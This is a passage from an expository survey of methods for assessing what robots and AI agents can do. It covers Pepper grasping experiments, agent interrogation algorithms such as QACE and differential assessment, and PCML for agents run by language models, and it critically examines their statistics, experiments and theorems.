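A gap this wide would seldom arise by chance, even with so few rounds. The averages and spreads that Khadke and Veloso report imply that Pepper cleared three or four objects in every round with favorable types and never more than three in the others. Yet about half its tries failed even on the favorable types. It cleared most of those objects because it could try again. A robot that succeeds on 52 percent of tries will pick up an object within three tries 89 percent of the time. The same robot would be of little use if dropping the object once would break it.

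### How far 70 experiments go

Twelve object types and two arms make 24 combinations, so each run included about three tries of each combination. If the prior is uniform and both arms give the same results, three tries can produce only four different scores.

| Successes in 3 tries | Estimated success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

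One lucky grasp with each arm raises the score by about 0.15. A combination that works half the time will succeed on all three tries in one run out of eight. Requiring a high score in both runs reduces the number of types that pass by luck. The table-clearing results suggest that the favorable types really were easier, but they do not show that the model ranked all 12 correctly.

Choosing objects at random is also a weak baseline. A person who had watched Pepper for ten minutes might have left it the small, light objects without a model's help, and the study had no rounds in which people relied on their own judgment.

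*What Can This Robot Do?* (Khadke, 2018), a master's thesis that extends the work, provides some evidence on how good that judgment is. Khadke showed people videos of two or three attempts at each task and asked what would affect the robots' performance. Many correctly expected NAO to have trouble kicking on different kinds of turf. But many also thought Pepper could lift an object of just under a pound, when it has difficulty even with half a pound. The video showed Pepper using only its right arm, and many concluded that it could not reliably use both, though it can.

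### What the thesis changed

An earlier version of Khadke and Veloso's paper covered only NAO and had no score for ranking conditions. The thesis keeps the Pepper data unchanged but lets the learner remove factors as well as add them. The learner adds a factor if R is above one threshold in at least one situation, and removes it if R is below a second threshold in all situations.

The learner can also handle quantities such as weight without anyone first dividing them into "light" and "heavy". It starts by treating all weights alike. Once it has enough results, it considers splitting the range halfway between each pair of neighboring tested weights, and computes how much each split would raise the mutual information between the situation and the outcome. It keeps the best split if the gain is large enough, and then looks for another.

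Khadke tested these additions on simulated robots that could pick up only small, light balls and boxes. The learner's initial model included two irrelevant factors, the object's pose and surface finish, and omitted its size, shape and weight. In 60 runs, it reached the right model about 93 percent of the time. When the initial model included weight but the learner had to find the half-pound cutoff itself, it succeeded in almost 80 percent of runs. In the rest, it kept an irrelevant factor, missed a relevant one, or divided the weights wrongly, and an owner would not know whether this had happened.

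The thesis also describes a way to suggest which tasks to test. A neural network compares a photo of the new robot with pictures of four robots whose abilities are known, and the learner takes its candidate tasks from the closest match. Khadke collected 150 images, and 86 percent of the matches were correct on those held back for testing. However, a match counts as correct whenever both robots belong to the same category, such as drones or humanoids, so matching a Roomba with a Braava would count.

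A person still has to list the factors that might matter, and the learner cannot discover one that is missing from the list, such as glare from a window. It also cannot distinguish a failure that better software would fix from one that no update could, such as failing to lift a weight too heavy for the motors. Khadke identifies this as a problem for future work, along with the assumption that every experiment requires the same resources.

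### Sharing results and counting costs

Much of the data shortage comes from keeping a separate entry for every situation. If Pepper drops a large, heavy box, the model's estimate for a large, heavy cylinder does not change. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses models in which each result also updates the estimates for similar conditions. One of these, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar results, and learns from the data how quickly that similarity fades as each factor changes.

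They tested a robot arm on three tasks: lifting a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position, the height of the table and the placement of a camera. They ran all 2,331 workable combinations on the real robot, at about a minute each, so that they could check their estimates against the results. They then simulated shorter tests by drawing up to 100 of these results per task, either all at random or by active choice after the first 30.

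Active choice typically matched the best accuracy of random choice with 20 to 40 fewer trials, though Liao and colleagues call random choice "a strong baseline". At a minute per trial, that saves at most 40 minutes. Sharing results between conditions saved more, since a model fitted to 100 trials, whether chosen actively or at random, described well how the robot's performance varied over more than 700 combinations. This works when the factors have a natural order, such as position on a table, but it is less obvious what makes two household objects similar for a robot's gripper.

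Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, drop the assumption of equal costs. They divide the information they expect from a test by the cost of setting it up:

value = I / (λc + 1)

Here, I is the expected information, c is the cost of switching from the current task to the next, and λ sets how much that cost matters. With this rule, a tester would try several things with the objects already on the table before fetching new ones. In tests on existing results from real robots and simulators, rules based on expected information often estimated average performance at lower cost than random choice did, but they were only marginally better at capturing the full spread of outcomes.

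The formula has no term for what happens when the robot fails. Anwar and colleagues point out that a failed attempt can take more work than a successful one if somebody has to clean up spilled milk. For an owner testing an unfamiliar robot at home, this may be the drawback that matters most, because the owner learns most from tests whose results are hard to predict, and in those tests the robot might drop the glass.

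## Questioning a planning agent to learn its actions and capabilities

Pulkit Verma, Siddharth Srivastava and their colleagues at Arizona State University have built a series of methods that learn what a robot can do by testing it in a simulator, where it can drop a glass a thousand times without doing any real damage. Their learner puts the simulated robot in one situation after another and records what happens when it tries a given sequence of actions. The resulting model consists of general rules, unlike Khadke and Veloso's tables, which needed a separate entry for every combination of conditions. For example, the rule "the robot can pick up anything on the floor if its hand is empty" covers every object in every room.

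### An action as preconditions and effects

Rules of this kind come from automated planning, the branch of AI that deals with finding sequences of actions to reach a goal. A planning program describes the world with predicates, which are statements with blanks in them, such as "x is on the floor". Once an object fills the blank, the statement is either true or false. Each action has a precondition, which lists what must be true or false before the robot can take the action, and an effect, which lists what the action makes true or false. Everything else stays as it was. Verma and Srivastava, in *Learning Generalized Models by Interrogating Black-Box Autonomous Agents*, give the example of a laboratory robot with this action:

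| | pick(x) |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The hand is empty, and x is on the floor. |
| Effect | x is in the hand, the hand is not empty, and x is not on the floor. |

The learner starts with the names of the robot's actions and a list of predicates from the user, and has to work out which predicates belong in which actions. An action's precondition may require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. The action's effect may make the predicate true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Verma and Srivastava therefore counted nine options for each pair of predicate and action. Their later papers count seven, because two of the nine are redundant. An action that requires an empty hand doesn't need to make the hand empty, and the same goes for a full hand.

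Five predicates and four actions make 20 pairs, so there are 7^20 possible models (about 8 × 10^16), not 9^20 (about 10^19). Checking all 7^20 at a million models a second would still take about 2,500 years.

### How one answer removes a whole class of models

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) gets around this with the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, where "agent" means the subject. Each query consists of a starting state and a plan. The agent tries the plan, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended in. For example, if the laboratory robot starts with an empty hand and two bottles on the floor, and the plan is to pick up bottle 1 and then bottle 2, it completes one step and ends up holding bottle 1, with bottle 2 still on the floor.

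The algorithm starts from an empty model and settles one point at a time, rather than comparing complete models. One such point is whether the robot's hand must be empty before it can pick something up. There are three candidates: the hand must be empty, it must not be empty, or it doesn't matter. If the robot starts with an empty hand and picks up a bottle, the second candidate is wrong, and so is every complete model that contains it. With five predicates and four actions, this one answer rules out two-sevenths of all the models, or about 2 × 10^16.

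To choose between the two remaining candidates, the learner needs a state in which the hand is full. If the robot fails in that state, the action may require an empty hand, or it may require something the learner has not considered yet. Verma and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot loading a package into a truck. The learner is comparing two models that disagree about what loading does, and neither includes the requirement that the package be at the same place as the truck. The learner may pick a starting state in which the package is somewhere else. The robot then fails, but this is not evidence against either model, so the learner keeps both. It then looks for a state with additional facts in which loading works, and checks those facts one by one.

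The learner uses an ordinary planning program to find queries. It gives the program two copies of the starting state, one for each candidate, and the goal of reaching a point where the copies differ or where only one candidate allows the next action. Verma and colleagues prove that this planning problem has a solution exactly when some query of this type can tell the two candidates apart. If none can, the learner keeps both, just as Moore's experimenter had to merge states that no input could distinguish.

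They tested the algorithm on agents whose hidden models came from ten standard problems in the International Planning Competition. The table shows six of these. The second column gives the number of ways to fill a predicate's blanks with the objects an action involves.

| Problem | Predicates | Actions | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 48 |
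| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 134 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 535 |

Gripper allows up to 7^15 models, or nearly five trillion, and 17 queries were enough to find the right one. Verma and colleagues also ran FAMA, an earlier program that learns from recordings of an agent's behavior. It sometimes got close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling, so a user would not know when to stop. The recordings they gave it were random, so the comparison does not separate the effect of choosing the queries from that of the rest of the algorithm.

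### Starting states and truthful answers

Most of these queries took a few hundredths of a second. If someone had to set up each starting state by hand, at the minute per trial that Liao and colleagues needed for their robot arm, the 370 queries for Rovers would take more than six hours. Some starting states would be impossible to set up. *Learning Interpretable Action Models of Simulated Agents Through Agent Interrogation* (Marpally, 2021), a master's thesis on connecting the algorithm to simulators, lists ways a requested state can be invalid. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing blocks around a grid, a learner that combines predicates freely may request a state in which a square is both clear and a wall, or one in which the player has no location. Marpally's program checks each state and rejects the invalid ones.

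A household robot has the same problem, though less obviously. Predicates can easily describe a state in which the battery is empty and the robot is driving, but nobody can put the robot in that state. The learner also needs a reset between queries. In practice, the method therefore applies to robots that come with a good simulator. Verma and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, since developers already use simulators to build and test their systems. But an owner may not have access to one, and any mistake in the simulator will end up in the model.

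In the early version, Verma and Srivastava assumed that the agent always answers truthfully. The 2021 algorithm needs a weaker assumption, because the agent carries out the plan in a simulator and the learner observes the result. The learner still has to assume that the robot's software acts in the simulator as it would in a real kitchen.

Asking the agent for a forecast would take less effort than having it run anything. But Verma and Srivastava, in *Learning Causally Accurate Models for Autonomous Assessment of Deterministic Black-Box Agents*, point out that a model learned this way would reflect only the agent's assessment of itself. If a robot's planner wrongly predicts that the arm can lift a full bucket, the learner will record that it can, and more forecasts from the same planner will not expose the mistake. They also define a proper answer as one in which the agent can carry out every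 step it reports as completed and cannot take the next one. The learner would have to watch the agent try in order to check this.

### From keystrokes to capabilities

The 2021 algorithm describes actions whose names it already has. This would be of little use for some agents, as Verma and colleagues show in their 2022 work on capabilities, using a game modeled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero has to defeat a monster, get a key and leave through a door. The program playing the game has only keystrokes as its primitive actions, and the same keystroke can pick up the key or attack the monster, depending on where the hero stands and which way he faces.

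The 2022 method finds the capabilities first and then describes them:

1. The learner gives the program random tasks and records every state it passes through.
2. It translates these states into the user's vocabulary and drops repeats, since many different screens may have the same description. Each remaining change from one description to the next is a candidate capability.
3. It replaces particular objects with blanks and merges the candidates that then look alike. Defeating a monster in one square and defeating it in another become the same capability.
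4. It fills in the missing preconditions and effects by comparing pairs of candidate descriptions, as in the 2021 algorithm.

The last step needs a new kind of query because the program has no command for defeating a monster. The learner turns its plan into waypoints, which are states the program must reach in order, however it can. To test whether the monster must be alive beforehand, the learner puts the hero next to a living monster and sets a waypoint that matches this starting state except that the monster is gone. The program reaches it, so the learner rejects the description in which the monster must already be dead. The learner ends up with a readable rule that a hero next to a living monster can reach a state in which the monster is dead and its square is empty.

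Verma and colleagues tried the method on this game and three others, which involved cooking pasta, pushing blocks into holes and building a snowman. Some of the agents searched for a route to each waypoint, and others followed a hand-written policy. The number of queries rose with the size of the grid. Policy agents needed more queries than search agents in almost all cases, because they often failed to reach waypoints that did not fit their policy. These failures are useful because the game's rules may allow a move that a particular program will never make, and its user needs to know what it will do. Hand-written policies are fairly orderly, so these experiments provide little evidence about agents that learned their policies by trial and error.

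Someone also has to supply the vocabulary, with a definition of each term that a computer can evaluate. The vocabulary for the Zelda game has seven predicates, and none of them records which way the hero is facing, although some keystrokes work only when the hero faces a particular way. The method still works because the hero can always turn around. Its guarantees require that the agent can get from any raw state to any other with the same description, which is often impossible outside games. A sound cup and a cracked one may both count as "a cup on the table", but no robot can repair the cracked one. If the robot's grip only works on sound cups, the learner will get conflicting answers that its vocabulary can't explain.

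Verma and colleagues leave the choice of vocabulary to other research, which draws out the concepts users already have or teaches them a fixed set. When the learner sees the world through a camera, a program has to decide from the image which predicates are true, which adds another source of error. Marpally assumes that this program makes no mistakes.

To find out whether the descriptions help people, Verma and colleagues recruited 108 participants online and split them into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of the keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six capabilities that the method had learned in the Zelda game. Everyone then answered the same five questions, each of which showed two pictures of the game and asked how to get from the first to the second. The capability group was faster on every question, by a statistically significant margin, and gave more correct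 answers. (The researchers discarded 23 responses and analyzed 41 and 43, which leaves one of the 108 unaccounted for.)

The study supports a fairly narrow conclusion, because each group chose among answers in its own terms, and a few capabilities are easier to follow than a long string of keystrokes, regardless of who wrote the descriptions. A comparison with descriptions written by a person would have shown whether the learned ones are any good. Participants also were not asked what the program would fail to do, which someone worried about safety would most want to predict.

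### Queries that allow for chance

All these methods assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) drops this assumption. Its method, QACE, gets the names of the capabilities from the robot and learns when each one works and how likely each result is. In one example, a robot that serves in a café can pick up an item only if its arm is empty, its battery is charged, and it is at the same place as the item. In the paper's illustration, the robot then holds the item 70 percent of the time, loses its charge 20 percent of the time, and changes nothing 10 percent of the time.

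A fixed plan is a poor query for a robot like this. If the robot fails to pick up a can in the first step, telling it to put the can in the dishwasher no longer tests anything. QACE's queries are therefore policies. Under one such policy, the robot picks up an item if there is one on the table and its arm is empty, goes to the dishwasher if it is holding an item, and puts the item in once it is there. Each query also has a starting state, a stopping condition and a maximum number of steps. QACE writes the policy using a planning program that can handle uncertain outcomes. The program looks for a policy that is sure to reach a point where two candidate models disagree, whichever outcomes occur along the way.

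There are infinitely many probabilistic models, so QACE ignores the probabilities at first. It works out which results are possible, rejecting candidates much as the 2021 algorithm does, and runs each policy five times to give the less likely results a chance to appear. It then estimates the probabilities by counting how often each result occurred. If the robot ended up holding the item in 35 of 50 tries, the estimate is 70 percent. Many methods in automata learning rely on a teacher who checks the finished model and supplies a counterexample if it is wrong, but QACE learns only from the robot's behavior.

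Verma and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true probabilities as the number of repetitions grows without limit, provided that in some state each possible result can be told apart from the others. The guarantee is weaker for the number of tries a user might actually run. With five predicates and five repetitions, QACE tries each of the café robot's capabilities at least 50 times. An estimate of 70 percent from 50 tries could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction. A result that occurs once in a hundred tries, such as dropping a full tray, has about a 61 percent chance of not appearing in 50 tries, in which case the model would leave it out.

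They tested QACE on five simulated agents:

| Agent | Predicates | Capabilities | What is left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café server | 5 | 4 | Whether it picks up the item |
| Warehouse robot | 8 | 4 | Whether a delicate object breaks |
| Driver | 4 | 2 | Whether a tire goes flat |
| First responder | 13 | 10 | Whether treatment works |
| Elevator controller | 12 | 10 | Moves between elevators on one floor |

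The learner trained on a single problem with at most seven objects and was tested on problems with more. Verma and colleagues compared QACE with two versions of GLIB, a method in which an agent explores by setting itself goals far from its starting point. They ran each method 30 times on every agent except the café server, whose software did not work with GLIB. QACE needed at most 4 percent of the samples that the better-performing version of GLIB used to reach its final accuracy. QACE also finished sooner on three of the four agents. GLIB was slightly faster on the warehouse robot, which Verma and colleagues attribute to the robot having only two capabilities, though elsewhere they list four.

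The comparison probably favors QACE somewhat. GLIB was designed for agents that explore on their own, and Verma and colleagues had to adapt it. The four agents also came from planning competitions, so their behavior already fit the kind of model QACE learns. The café server is a better test in this respect, because its software works with continuous positions and angles. QACE still learned an accurate model of it, using predicates that the robot's own planning system supplied. None of the robots was physical. Verma and colleagues write that QACE can work without a simulator when safety is not at stake, but they leave it to future work to establish when it is safe to query a real robot.

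### Re-testing only what an update may have changed

An owner who already has a model of a robot will not want to relearn it from scratch after every software update. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) keep the old model and use a few observations of the updated agent to decide which parts of the model to check. Their example is a rover that could collect rock samples with its battery at least half full, but needs a full battery after an update. Mission planners who knew only the old rule would struggle to collect enough samples, and might not know why.

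New abilities are easy to spot, but lost abilities are much harder to detect by watching. If the old model requires a full battery and the rover collects a sample at half charge, one observation is enough to show that the model is out of date. If the rover loses the ability to collect samples at half charge, it stops doing so but never does anything the old model rules out. An observer cannot tell whether it is unable to collect them or has no reason to. The Combo j7 lost an ability in this way after a 2023 update made it stop mopping when it has trouble identifying the floor. Someone who saw it vacuum a kitchen without mopping would not learn that it used to do both there.

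Nayyar and colleagues solve this by having the agent always choose the shortest plan it can. Suppose the rover, at half charge, recharges before it collects a sample. The old model allows a shorter plan, collecting the sample at once, so something that plan relied on must have stopped working. The learner finds the first action where the two plans differ, marks all the old model's entries about that action as doubtful, and queries only those. If a robot recharged out of habit, without looking for the shortest plan, the learner would doubt entries that were still correct. This would waste some queries, but the answers would confirm those entries.

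In the experiments, Nayyar and colleagues took six planning problems, randomly changed the models to create outdated versions, and gave the learner a single recording of ten actions. The table shows four of the problems, with half of the entries in each model out of date. An entry is one predicate in the precondition or effect of one action. The 2021 algorithm started from scratch, and its column shows the figures for reaching the same accuracy as the differential method.

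| Problem | Entries in the model | Queries from scratch | Queries with the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

However, the differential method often stops before reaching the correct model, while the 2021 algorithm reaches it if it runs long enough. When more than half the entries had changed, the differential method's accuracy was at least 70 percent in five of the six problems. The mistakes are in entries whose changes did not show up in the ten recorded actions. These entries keep their old values, and the finished model does not distinguish them from correct ones. An owner who wants to know whether an update made the robot less safe would benefit from a longer recording. Nayyar and colleagues do not determine how large a change must be before it makes sense to start from scratch.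 They also assume that the old vocabulary still fits, which it may not if the update gives the robot a new way of sensing the floor.

Software engineers have a similar problem when they change a program and cannot repeat every test. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) adapts seven of their strategies to choosing a small set of tests for AI agents whose code the tester cannot see. Another approach in the paper uses earlier agents' results to pick tasks of medium difficulty, because a task that nearly all agents pass, or nearly all fail, does little to rank them. That makes sense for comparing agents, but not for checking whether an update has removed one of a robot's capabilities. The best tests for that include tasks the robot has always passed, since a single failure would be strong evidence of a change.

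## Testing robots run by language models

A robot controlled by a large language model is hard to test for two reasons. Nobody has a list of what it can do, because it will attempt whatever someone types, and it may act differently each time it gets the same instruction. Earlier query methods handled one of these problems but not both. The 2022 method of Verma and colleagues discovered an agent's capabilities without being given a list, but assumed that each capability always had the same result. Their later method, QACE, allowed results to vary by chance but needed the names of the capabilities in advance.

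*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) presents PCML, an algorithm that does both. Verma and Srivastava co-wrote the paper, and PCML, like their earlier methods, sets the agent tasks in a simulator. Three of the agents tested were run by language models, and one of those three controlled a simulated robot arm.

### Capabilities as intents with several possible results

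In PCML, a capability begins with an intent, which is a set of statements the agent should make true or false, such as "the mug is in the rack". The learner gives the agent this intent as a task and lets it act however it likes. To complete the description, the learner has to find a list of rules of the form

if the starting state meets condition C, then result 1 has probability p₁, result 2 has probability p₂, and so on.

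A rule can include side effects, half-finished attempts and runs in which nothing changed, as well as the intended result, so even a capability that nearly always fails gets a full description.

The learner finds intents much as the 2022 method found candidate capabilities. It starts with a random walk through the simulator and looks for changes in the user's description of the state. Suppose a red block moves from the table onto a blue one. "Red is on blue" becomes true, while "red is on the table" and "nothing is on blue" become false. Together, these changes form a candidate intent. PCML then substitutes other objects of the same type, so with four blocks it also adds the other eleven ways to put one block on another as candidates. It repeats the process whenever new results come in.

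PCML starts from changes that actually occurred, so it avoids testing for impossible outcomes, such as a block on top of itself. For the same reason, it can overlook a capability. If nothing in the random walk or the later tests switches on a stove, PCML will not test whether the agent can do it.

### A pessimistic and an optimistic model

The learner has results only for the states it has tested. PCML keeps two models that treat the untested states in opposite ways. Suppose a kitchen robot's task is to put a mug in the dishwasher rack. The mug always starts on the counter, but the dishwasher may be open or closed and the light may be on or off. The results below are invented.

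| Starting state | Dishwasher | Light | Results of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | On | Mug in the rack 20 times, no change 5 times |
| 2 | Open | Off | Mug in the rack 15 times, no change 10 times |
| 3 | Closed | On | No change 25 times |
| 4 | Closed | Off | Not tested |

PCML groups states in which the same set of results occurred. States 1 and 2 form one group, because in both the mug sometimes reached the rack and sometimes stayed where it was. State 3 forms another. Each group becomes a rule, and each rule gets two conditions:

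- The pessimistic condition accepts only the states in the group. For the first rule, these are states 1 and 2, so the dishwasher must be open.
- The optimistic condition accepts every state except those in other groups. For the first rule, this excludes only state 3, so the dishwasher must be open or the light must be off.

The two models therefore differ on state 4. The optimistic model allows the mug to reach the rack, since no test has ruled it out. The pessimistic model has no rule for that state and predicts no change. If the learner tests state 4 and the mug stays on the counter in all 25 runs, state 4 joins state 3, the optimistic condition narrows to "the dishwasher is open", and the models match. If the robot instead opens the dishwasher itself and then loads the mug, the learner adds a rule for this new result.

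When testing ends, PCML returns the pessimistic model, which Bramblett and colleagues consider safer for unseen states. This model never predicts a success that nobody has observed, so it is safer for an owner who wants to rely on the robot, but not for one who worries about damage. In state 4, for example, the robot might pull at the closed door and drop the mug, but the model would predict that nothing happens.

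### Searching for a policy on which the models disagree

To test state 4, the learner has to get the robot there, and it does this by having the robot use its other capabilities. It looks for a policy that leads to different outcomes under the two models. To measure the difference, Bramblett and colleagues chose the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

P and Q are the probabilities that the two models give to each final state s, and the sum runs over all final states. The distance is 0 when the models give the same probabilities and 1 when they have no predicted state in common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Khadke and Veloso used, would be awkward here because it can become infinite when one model gives zero probability to a state that the other gives a positive probability, which often happens with these two models.

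Suppose the robot is in state 2, with the dishwasher open and the light off. Asking it to load the mug would be a useless query, because both models predict the same outcome in state 2 and the distance is 0. A better policy is to ask it to close the dishwasher first and then load the mug. Suppose both models predict that the dishwasher closes 80 percent of the time. When it does, the optimistic model predicts a 70 percent chance that the mug reaches the rack, while the pessimistic model predicts that the mug always stays on the counter. The models' predictions are the same for runs in which the dishwasher stays open, so the distance is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

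With many capabilities there are far too many sequences to check them all. PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. It grows a tree whose branches are the capabilities the agent could attempt next, simulates them under both models, and returns more often to branches where the models came apart. At each state s, it picks the capability c with the highest value of

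Q(s, c) + κ √(ln N(s) / N(s, c))

Q is the current estimate of how much disagreement c leads to, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, and N(s, c) is the number of times it has tried c there. The constant κ, which was √2 in the experiments, sets how strongly the search favors branches it has tried less often. Suppose the search has visited a state 110 times, trying one capability 100 times and another 10 times, and their estimates are 0.3 and 0.1. The formula gives 0.61 for the first and 1.07 for the second, so the search tries the second again in case its estimate is too low.

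Bramblett and colleagues built two versions. PCML-E keeps exact probabilities for every state the agent might be in. PCML-S follows one sampled state at a time and rewards the search only for reaching states that one model allows and the other rules out. If the agent ends up in such a state, one of the models must be wrong, so the search can stop exploring that branch. PCML-S also produces policies that respond to what happened, so if the dishwasher failed to close, the policy can repeat the instruction to close it.

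The agent carries out the chosen policy 25 times from the same starting state. PCML adds the results to its data, rebuilds both models, and usually starts the next query from one of the states where the previous query ended, favoring those it has tested least. It can stop early after 20 queries in a row produce nothing new.

### What the tests found

The agents differed widely in how they made decisions.

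| Agent | What makes its decisions | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which chooses from a list of skills | A simulated mobile robot with an arm, at a table with four blocks and a cup |
| MiniGrid | GPT-4.1-mini | A 7-by-7 grid with two locked doors, a key and lava |
| Rendered blocksworld | Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, which sees a picture | Three blocks |
| Overcooked | A policy trained by reinforcement learning | A kitchen laid out on a grid |
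| LAO* | A planning algorithm | Several planning problems with chance outcomes, including blocksworld |

By late 2026 all three language models were small, old or both. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini is a smaller version of a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same arm. The experiments are better evidence about the learner, and an erratic agent is arguably a harder test of it.

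Bramblett and colleagues compared PCML with a learner that built its models in the same way but ran random sequences of 30 capabilities. The difference between the two therefore comes from the choice of queries. To score a model, they had each agent attempt a thousand further sequences and compared the results with the model's predictions:

error = average of |share of runs in which the agent made the change − share in which the model predicted it|

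The average covers every change that occurred in either set of runs. If the mug reaches the rack 60 percent of the time and the model's figure is 70 percent, that change contributes an error of 0.1.

On MiniGrid, PCML-S had about 60 percent less error than random testing. PCML-E achieved a similar reduction on Overcooked, where it did better than PCML-S. In blocksworld, random testing looked competitive at first but eventually needed 19 times as many executions to reach the same error. In a problem about first responders, some results required a particular sequence of capabilities. Unlike random testing, PCML found these sequences consistently.

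On SayCan the reduction was only about 20 percent. Bramblett and colleagues attribute this to the agent's extreme randomness, which makes it hard to steer. For example, the agent manages to put the green block on the yellow one about 6 percent of the time. If a query needs that step first, there is a 21 percent chance that none of the 25 runs gets past it. The agent that played blocksworld from pictures was similarly erratic. PCML had an early advantage with that agent, then leveled off once it had found the changes the agent could produce.

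Before computing these scores, Bramblett and colleagues removed capabilities that the agent never achieved and rules under which it never achieved its intent. They wanted to concentrate on what the agents could do, so a low error is not evidence that the model is good at predicting which attempts never succeed. The researchers also repeated the whole learning process only five times each for MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked, and ten times for the other problems.

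The learned rules themselves are easier to interpret than the scores.

| Agent | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeded about 6 percent of the time, picked up the whole tower 40 percent of the time, and otherwise failed in many ways, such as knocking blocks down |
| MiniGrid | Go to the northwest quarter of the grid | Succeeded 10 percent of the time, but picked up a key and opened a door that it did not need |
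| MiniGrid | Get the blue key, which is in the southwest | Succeeded 80 percent of the time from the northwest, but failed when it started near the key |
| LAO* | Place block A | Always chose block C if nothing was on it, and otherwise block B |

An owner who saw only an ordinary success rate would know that the SayCan agent usually fails to stack the green block, but not that it is more than six times as likely to lift the whole tower. The rule does not explain the failure, but Bramblett and colleagues traced part of it to the agent's vision software, which often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when they are close together. An agent with a better language model might still lift the wrong block if its vision software made the same mistake. PCML treats the language model, the vision software and the arm's skills as one black box, which suits an owner who wants to predict what the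 robot will do but is less helpful to an engineer who has to repair it.

The LAO* result is ambiguous in a different way, because the model records the planner's habit in the same form as a physical limit. The planner could put block A on block B, but it breaks ties in favor of block C. Someone who read the resulting rule as a limit might conclude that A can go on B only when C is covered. Bramblett and colleagues list this as an open problem, since the habit would disappear if someone changed how the planner breaks ties.

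They also had to give up general rules. In an earlier version, they merged rules about particular objects and places into rules with blanks for those objects and places, as in the methods for planning agents, but the merged rules predicted badly. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others that were connected in the same way, so a rule like "the robot can pick up a key from any neighboring quarter" would have been false. Without general rules, the learner has to test each combination separately, and twenty independent yes-or-no statements describe more than a million states.

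### What the theorems guarantee

Bramblett and colleagues prove five theorems about PCML. They call a model sound if every change it allows appears in the data, and complete if it allows every change in the data. A change here is a starting state, a capability and the state that followed.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PCML built both models from the data | The pessimistic model is sound and complete with respect to the data, and the optimistic model is "sound" |
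| 2 | The vocabulary can express the agent's true model | Some finite set of further observations would make the two models agree |
| 3 | As in 2, and the learner has seen every possible result of every capability in every state | If the two models agree, they match the true model |
| 4 | The vocabulary can express the true model of a capability, and the number of samples is unlimited | The error of the learned model for that capability goes to zero |
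| 5 | As in 2, and the two models agree | Any model that is complete with respect to the data matches the true one |

The word "sound" in the first theorem appears to be a mistake for "complete". The proof shows only that the optimistic model is complete, and the model can't be sound in general because its purpose is to allow untested changes. In the dishwasher example, it allows the mug to reach the rack from state 4, although the data contain no such change. The mistake does not affect the other results, because they rely on completeness.

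The third theorem is the most useful, and it can be proved by contradiction. Suppose the two models agree but the data lack some change that the agent can make. By assumption, the learner has seen every possible result wherever it tested, so it must never have tried the relevant capability in the relevant state. The optimistic model would then allow the change and the pessimistic model would not, which contradicts their agreement. This agreement concerns only which results are possible. The fourth theorem covers their probabilities, but it gives no guarantee after a finite number of runs.

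The fifth theorem omits the assumption that the data already contain every possible change, although its proof relies on it. As worded, the theorem implies that if the models agree, they are right. That can be false without the assumption. If the robot drops the mug once in a hundred tries but has not yet dropped it in any test, both models leave the drop out, so they agree but are wrong.

The proof of the fourth theorem has a smaller gap. It counts results separately for each state, but a rule gives the same probabilities to every state that meets its condition. If the robot's true success rate is 80 percent with the light on and 60 percent with it off, a single rule that gives 70 percent for both will be off by ten percentage points in each case, however many runs the learner adds.

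As with Moore's machines, better tests cannot remove the need for such assumptions. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* presents impossibility results for capabilities that must hold in every case. Black-box tests cannot in general establish that a hidden program has a property on every input, even when the program is a logic circuit of limited size. PCML avoids this limit by assuming a finite vocabulary and requiring data on every state, which is feasible for a few blocks on a table but not for a furnished house.

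### Results that 25 runs miss

If a result has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For PCML's 25 runs, this gives:

| True probability of the result | Chance of missing it in 25 runs | Runs needed to bring that chance below 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.3% | 18 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |

A missed result can still appear if later queries pass through the same state. But the search looks for states where the models disagree, and a result missing from both models creates no disagreement. Once PCML finds no policy that separates the models, it tries random ones, which may reveal the missing result by chance. The problem can be worse than the table suggests when a policy has several steps, because only some of the 25 runs may reach the last step.

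Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as a claim that needs its own statistical test. The tester sets a threshold and checks whether the results are strong enough to conclude that the true rate is below it. By the standard calculation, after 25 runs without a drop, a tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the robot drops the mug less than about 11 percent of the time. The paper also describes a procedure that checks the evidence after each trial and needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. PCML runs every query the same number of times, so a similar rule might let it use fewer runs on clear cases and more on doubtful ones.

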